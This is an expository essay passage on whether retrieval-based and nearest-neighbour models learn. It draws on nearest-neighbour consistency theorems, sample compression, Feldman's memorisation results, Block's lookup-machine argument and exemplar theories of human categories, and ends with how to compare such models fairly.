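Under a widely used definition from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works internally. Adding letters to a filing cabinet only lets it return those letters, but adding examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier makes it better at classifying items that aren't stored. The image classifier of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, became more accurate as its store grew while its encoder stayed the same, so by Mitchell's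 definition the system learned from the additional images.

Mathematicians have also worked out how accurate such a classifier can become. Suppose that 90% of fruits weighing 143 g are apples and 10% are plums. Anyone who knows only the weight does best to answer "apple" every time, and is wrong 10% of the time, an unavoidable error called the Bayes error. With very many stored examples, the nearest neighbour also weighs almost exactly 143 g, so it is an apple with probability 0.9. The one-neighbour rule is wrong if the neighbour is an apple and the new fruit is a plum, or the other way round. Each case has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total error is 18%.

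For two labels and a Bayes error of $R^*$, Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the error R of the one-neighbour rule, in the limit of infinitely many examples, satisfies

$$R^*\le R\le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

The error is therefore at most twice the lowest possible error. The proof assumes that label probabilities change smoothly with the measurements, so that fruits of almost the same weight are about equally likely to be apples.

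Increasing k, the number of neighbours that vote, brings the error closer to the minimum. In the fruit example, the chance of error is above the minimum only when most of the neighbours happen to be plums, which becomes less likely as k increases.

| Neighbours | Error with an unlimited store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 10.7% |
| Best possible | 10.0% |

With any fixed k, a small gap remains. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the gap disappears if k grows without limit but becomes an ever smaller share of the store. For example, k could be the square root of the number of examples, which gives 100 neighbours out of 10,000 and 1,000 out of a million. As the store grows, more neighbours then vote, and they still get closer. The theorem holds however the data are distributed. It also covers weighted votes, if the total weight of distant examples and the largest weight of any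 single example both shrink to zero. A kNN-LM that always gave one neighbour 99.8% of the weight, as in the rugby example, would not meet the condition on single examples, however large its store.

These theorems show that storing examples and voting can be enough to learn almost anything learnable, but they assume that the store grows without limit. Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss (2017), in *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression*, point out that how fast the error falls can depend exponentially on the number of dimensions. The error with a real store of photographs could therefore be far from its limit, and much of an encoder's value comes from making the problem easier than this worst case.

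Many retrieval systems do more than vote. *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models* (2022) analyses a system that fits a small model to the stored examples within a certain distance of the query and uses it for that one prediction. Its main theorem limits how far the expected loss can exceed that of the best possible predictor. Part of this limit is the usual gap between results on training examples and on new ones, but here it applies only within the query's neighbourhood. A very simple model may fit a small neighbourhood well, but it has fewer examples to learn from.

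### Learning as compression

The second objection is that keeping all the data looks like the opposite of learning, because prediction is linked to compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a program can use a language model to encode a text without loss, and that a token with probability p then takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits. A two-token text whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 takes up 1 + 3 = 4 bits. The usual training loss of a language model is the average number of bits per token, so training it to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

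Dowe and Hajek applied a similar idea to tests of machine intelligence. They wanted any program taking such a test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world, according to McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013).

A full store does badly by this standard. The original kNN-LM's lower perplexity on WikiText-103 saves 0.21 bits per word, or about 6.6 kilobytes over the 250,000-word test set. The store's compressed keys take up 6.6 gigabytes, a million times as much. A recipient could rebuild the keys from the original text, but those 103 million words would still take up far more space than the store saves. The store would reduce the total size only if people used it to compress an enormous amount of new text.

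But a model can also compress its data by keeping only a few examples. Suppose we want to describe a set of points in a plane with the smallest upright rectangle that contains them all. At most four points determine this rectangle, one for each side, so we can discard the rest and still draw it. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce sample compression schemes, which Littlestone and Warmuth proposed in 1986.

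In such a scheme, a compressor receives a labelled sample S and keeps a subset T of at most k examples, along with at most b bits of additional information σ. A reconstructor receives only T and σ, and must produce a rule h that correctly labels every example in S, including the discarded ones. Both k and b must be the same for every sample size.

One example is enough for the five fruits. The compressor keeps the heaviest plum, which weighs 140 g, and the reconstructor labels anything up to that weight a plum and anything heavier an apple. The same scheme works for a million fruits, provided that every plum is lighter than every apple.

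Compression of this kind gives a statistical guarantee that the rule will work on most new items, because the discarded examples act as a test. The scheme can produce at most 1,001 rules from 1,000 randomly chosen fruits, one for each fruit it might keep and one for a sample without plums. If a rule is wrong for at least 2% of all fruits, the chance that it is right for the other 999 in the sample is at most $0.98^{999}$, or about $1.7\times10^{-9}$. The chance that any of the 1,001 rules is this bad and still fits the whole sample is therefore less than two in a million. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes the general theorem as a provable form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The argument gives no guarantee for a store that keeps all 1,000 fruits, because none are left over as a test.

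Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether the reverse is true, meaning that for every learnable class of rules, a few examples are enough to rebuild a rule that fits the sample. For questions with two possible answers, a class is learnable if its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. Weight thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can label the lighter of two fruits an apple and the heavier one a plum.

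Moran and Yehudayoff answered yes in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), but the number of examples in their scheme could grow exponentially with d. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues published a proof that about $d^2\log^2 d$ examples are enough. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, the new bound reduces the number from about $10^{30}$ to about 440,000. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof on its own.

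The new scheme rebuilds a weighted vote among many rules. The compressor and the reconstructor share an ordered list of all the rules in the class. The compressor keeps some examples without their labels. For every way of labelling these examples that the class allows, the reconstructor takes the first rule on the list that produces it. A smaller number of labelled examples sets the weight of each of these rules, and the weighted vote labels every example in the original sample correctly. The theorem limits how much the compressor has to keep but does not limit how long the calculation takes. It is still unknown whether keeping a number of examples proportional to d is always enough.

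When there are two possible answers, a class of functions is therefore learnable exactly when its training samples can be compressed to a fixed number of examples. With infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes have no such compression scheme, because the number of examples to keep has to grow with the sample.

Kontorovich and colleagues studied a way to compress a nearest-neighbour store. For a given distance γ, the algorithm keeps a subset of the examples such that every example lies within γ of a kept one and no two kept examples lie that close together. Each kept example then takes the majority label of the examples that are closer to it than to any other kept example. The algorithm tries every useful value of γ and picks the one with the lowest guaranteed bound on error.

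With γ = 40 g, the method could reduce the five fruits to those at 60 g and 140 g. The 140 g plum would be relabelled "apple", because three apples lie closer to it than to the 60 g plum. The compressed store would misclassify that plum, but it may do better on new fruits if the plum was unusually heavy. Kontorovich and colleagues proved that the error of this method approaches the Bayes error as the data grow, as long as the space has a finite number of dimensions in a certain technical sense. The error of the one-neighbour rule on a full store does so only if the labels contain no randomness. However, a kept entry's label in the compressed store depends on other examples, so deleting one of those examples exactly may require rerunning the algorithm.

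### Why rare cases can require memorising

Some data resist compression because they contain many rare cases with little in common. Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a learning algorithm may have to memorise the labels of such cases to be nearly as accurate as possible. For an algorithm A and a data set S, the memorisation of example i is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained on } S]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without example } i],$$

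where h is the trained model. If the model gets an image right 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its memorisation is 0.85.

Pictures of birds, for example, fall into many small groups, such as a particular species photographed from below. In a data set of n examples, many of these groups appear only once. Some of them make up about 1/n of all pictures, so more pictures from these groups are likely to come up. Others are flukes that will almost never recur. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it belongs to. An algorithm that ignores all such examples loses accuracy on the groups that recur, so an accurate algorithm has to memorise the flukes as well.

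Feldman's theorem puts a number on this loss. The excess error, compared with the best possible algorithm, is at least

$$\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of examples seen once that the model gets wrong}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Take 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% come from groups that appear only once, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a model that memorises none of these examples gets about 90% of them wrong. Its excess error is then 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable 15%.

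Experiments support the theory. Differential privacy prevents a model from memorising individual labels. The private models that Feldman cites scored 98% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for ordinary models, and 82.7% on house numbers, against 92.8%. Private models err mostly on unusual examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised images in ImageNet and other collections, and found that removing them lowered accuracy. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model much worse at classifying the test image.

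The theorem applies only when a model has no good way to infer the rare label from the rest of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical data sets, and warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

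The theorem does not require the memorised labels to be in the weights. A nearest-neighbour store can hold them just as well, and Feldman expects the theory to fit nearest-neighbour methods, because an example's label directly affects predictions for similar items. But the store helps only if the search finds the right entry, and kNN-LMs often fail to find it for rare words.

### Whether only the encoder has learned

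A more modest objection is that the whole system performs well because of its encoder. The strongest evidence for this comes from the image classifiers, where the same store worked well with a trained encoder but was nearly useless with an untrained one.

The same is true of text. In the tests of Khandelwal and colleagues, matching word sequences improved perplexity by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for a search with the network's own embeddings. The choice of embedding also mattered a lot:

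| Embedding used as the key | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No store | 17.96 |
| Final output of the network | 17.07 |
| Input to the last feed-forward stage | 16.06 |

All the stores held the same next words, so the gain depended on how well the embeddings placed related contexts near each other. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than learning to predict the next word.

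Infini-gram, however, works well with exact matches alone. Learned similarity seems to matter most when the store is too small to contain the exact phrase.

The objection is also incomplete for image stores, because a fixed encoder becomes more useful as the store grows. Geirhos and colleagues' system could classify pictures from new categories once the store contained examples of them, without any change to the encoder's weights. The encoder had learned a general way to compare pictures, and the stored examples determined which answers the system could give. Mitchell's definition covers the whole program's performance, so it doesn't require either part to have done all the learning.

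### Block's lookup machine

A model could also learn in Mitchell's sense without being intelligent. The best-known argument that lookup systems aren't intelligent is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

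Block asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a limited number of words, so the number of conversations is finite. A large team of programmers records all those in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

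This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters. Block therefore holds that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

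An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, so there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing just one reply to each remark would save space, but 50 remarks by the judge would still produce about $10^{750}$ branches. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot think that, because of this size, the argument works only against someone who defines thinking as passing the test, and does not affect the test's value in the real world. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is must hold for every conceivable machine, including ones that nobody could build.

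McDermott disputes the comparison with a toaster. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating its answers in advance and storing them in a table. If someone wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle do this for every possible conversation, without anyone having to think of the replies. McDermott argues that if we would call the original program intelligent, we can't simply deny that the table is intelligent too. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

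Models that search by similarity don't need a recording of the exact conversation so far, as Block's machine does. That requirement is why the machine's table has to be so large. A kNN-LM with a store of only 103 million entries can make a prediction for a context that has never occurred, so it does some work that nobody did in advance. Infini-gram is closer to Block's machine because it requires an exact match, but only for the end of the context.

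Block's point about borrowed intelligence still partly applies. If a passage in the store is nearly identical to the input, the next word comes from a human author, and a good prediction is little evidence of the model's own ability. Block also expects a truly intelligent machine to have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Similarity search is a general way to learn from examples, but the weak results of kNN-LMs on reasoning suggest that it is not a general way to solve problems. However, a model's use of stored examples does not by itself settle whether it has learned, since a layer of an ordinary network can also be written as a sum over its training inputs.

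### Exemplar theories of human categories

Some psychologists think that people also classify things by comparing them with remembered examples. Medin and Schaffer proposed such a theory in 1978, and Nosofsky extended it in 1986 as the generalised context model. In a simple version, the probability that a person puts an item x into category A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{i}e^{-c\,d(x,i)}},$$

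where d is the distance between two items, the lower sum covers all the remembered examples, and c measures how sharply the person distinguishes between them. This is almost the same formula as the one a kNN-LM uses to combine its neighbours. Nosofsky's model also lets people pay more attention to some features than to others, which changes the distances.

Medin and Schaffer tested the theory with items that differed in a few features, such as shape and colour. People learned an item more easily when it closely resembled other members of its category than when it was more typical overall but had fewer close matches. Allen and Brooks found in 1991 that examples can even interfere with a rule people know. Their participants learned an explicit rule for classifying drawings of imaginary animals, but made more mistakes on new animals that looked like one they had already seen from the other category.

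The main rival theory holds that people store a summary of each category, called a prototype. In experiments by Posner and Keele, people learned to classify distorted versions of a few original dot patterns. They later classified the originals well, although they had never seen them. Forming a prototype would explain this result, but an exemplar model can also produce it. Suppose someone has seen three patterns, each of which differs from the original in one feature and from each of the other two patterns in two features. The table gives each pattern's total similarity to the three remembered ones.

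| Pattern | Precise memory, c = 1 | Vague memory, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never shown | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| One of the three patterns shown | 1.27 | 1.74 |

When memory is vague, the original pattern fits the category better than the patterns the person saw, even though the model stores no prototype.

Knowlton and Squire reported in 1993 that people with amnesia classified dot patterns about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising which patterns they had seen. This suggested that categories don't depend on memories of examples. Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 1998 that an exemplar model could reproduce both results if the patients had a lower c (sensitivity to differences between patterns), because recognising a single pattern requires a more precise memory than classifying it.

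Other findings are harder to explain with examples alone. Smith and Minda found in 1998 that prototype models described people's choices better early in learning, especially with large categories, while exemplar models did better later. People can also follow a stated rule before they have seen any examples. They probably use several methods, and an exemplar model's good fit to their choices doesn't prove that the brain stores each example separately. We would still say that a person who classifies birds by remembering earlier ones has learned something, so a machine's use of examples is a poor reason to say it has learned nothing.

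### How to compare these models fairly

People who agree that such a model learns may still disagree about its size. The main results table in Khandelwal and colleagues' paper lists 247 million trainable parameters for the network both with and without the store. This is correct, because nobody trained the store's entries separately. But the store's 103 million keys, with 1,024 numbers each, contain about 105 billion numbers, more than 400 times the number of weights in the network.

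The comparison between RETRO and GPT-3 has the same problem. RETRO had far fewer weights, but its store of two trillion tokens would take up 4 TB even at two bytes per token. GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each. Disk space is much cheaper than the fast memory that weights need, so adding the size of the store to the size of the weights would overstate the store's cost. A more useful comparison lists separately the number of weights, the size of the store, the time per prediction, and how much text each model could draw on, whether for training or for lookups.

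Overlap between the store and the test can distort results much more. In one test of the original kNN-LM, a passage about Anzac Day ended with "thousands of people gather at memorials in both nations, as well as Turkey, to". The store contained nearly the same passage from another article. Retrieval from the store gave the correct next word, "honour", a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.025 from the network alone. Such copying is useful when texts repeat each other, but it doesn't show that the model can handle new material.

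The RETRO paper tests how much the model's advantage depends on overlap between the test texts and the training data. It splits the test texts into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar chunks in the training data, and measures the longest run of tokens that each pair shares. It then recalculates the scores using only test chunks whose overlap is within a chosen limit. RETRO still did better than an ordinary network of the same size when the longest shared run was at most eight tokens, so its advantage did not come entirely from copying. But the advantage was larger when there was more overlap. On WikiText-103, using the full retrieval store reduced perplexity from about 23 to about 4, largely because the store contained parts of the test articles.

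*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund et al., 2023) found that most of the gain from this kind of retrieval came from tokens that appeared in both the retrieved text and the test text. Overlap also helps ordinary networks, because they memorise some of their training text, but they often need many repetitions to do so, whereas a retrieval model can look up text that appears in its store only once.

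Removing every similar passage would be too strict, because a store is supposed to help with new cases that resemble old ones. In Feldman's rare groups, for example, a remembered picture of a bird helps a model recognise a different picture of the same species. The test has to exclude the same picture or sentence, but not the same species or subject. For text, researchers can report scores at several limits of overlap, as the RETRO paper does, or test the model on documents written after the store was complete. New documents can still quote old ones, so it makes sense to do both.
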